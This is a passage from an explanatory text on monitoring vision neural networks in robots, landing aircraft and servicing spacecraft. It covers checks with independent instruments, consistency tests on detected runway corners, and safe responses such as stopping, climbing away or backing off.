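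Other conditions can't be described by a short list of numbers. A failed satellite may have lost a panel since its designers drew the 3D model, maintenance crews repaint runway markings, and people leave unexpected things on tables. Developers can test examples of these, but they can't show that the examples cover everything that may happen. X-Plane's failure to prepare a detector for other picture sources belongs in this group, because nobody has a short list of numbers that describes how a simulator's pictures differ from a camera's.

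A system can measure the first kind of condition and compare it with the tested limits. Heo and colleagues used printed markers on a table to track handheld cameras, and a robot could use the same markers to stop when someone has knocked its camera out of place. An aircraft can check its distance and angles with its other navigation instruments. The measurement should not come from the network being checked, because that network's pose estimate can be wrong and still fall well within the limits.

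The second kind requires a check on the result. The four corners of a runway give eight picture coordinates, but the aircraft's pose has only six unknowns. If the second network marks the edge of a shadow as a corner, there will usually be no pose that fits all eight coordinates well. Bougacha and colleagues cite a landing system by Valentin and colleagues whose monitor builds on RAIM, a satellite navigation method that tests whether redundant measurements agree. Such a check can miss errors, for example when the detector picks the parallel runway next to the intended one. The four corners will still agree with one another, and only a comparison with a map or another instrument will reveal the mistake.

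A network's own confidence is a weaker warning, as the tests on random poses showed. The system also needs a safe way to respond to any warning. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for help. An aircraft on approach can't stop, so the warning has to come while it still has enough height and speed to climb away. A servicing spacecraft needs enough distance and fuel to back off.
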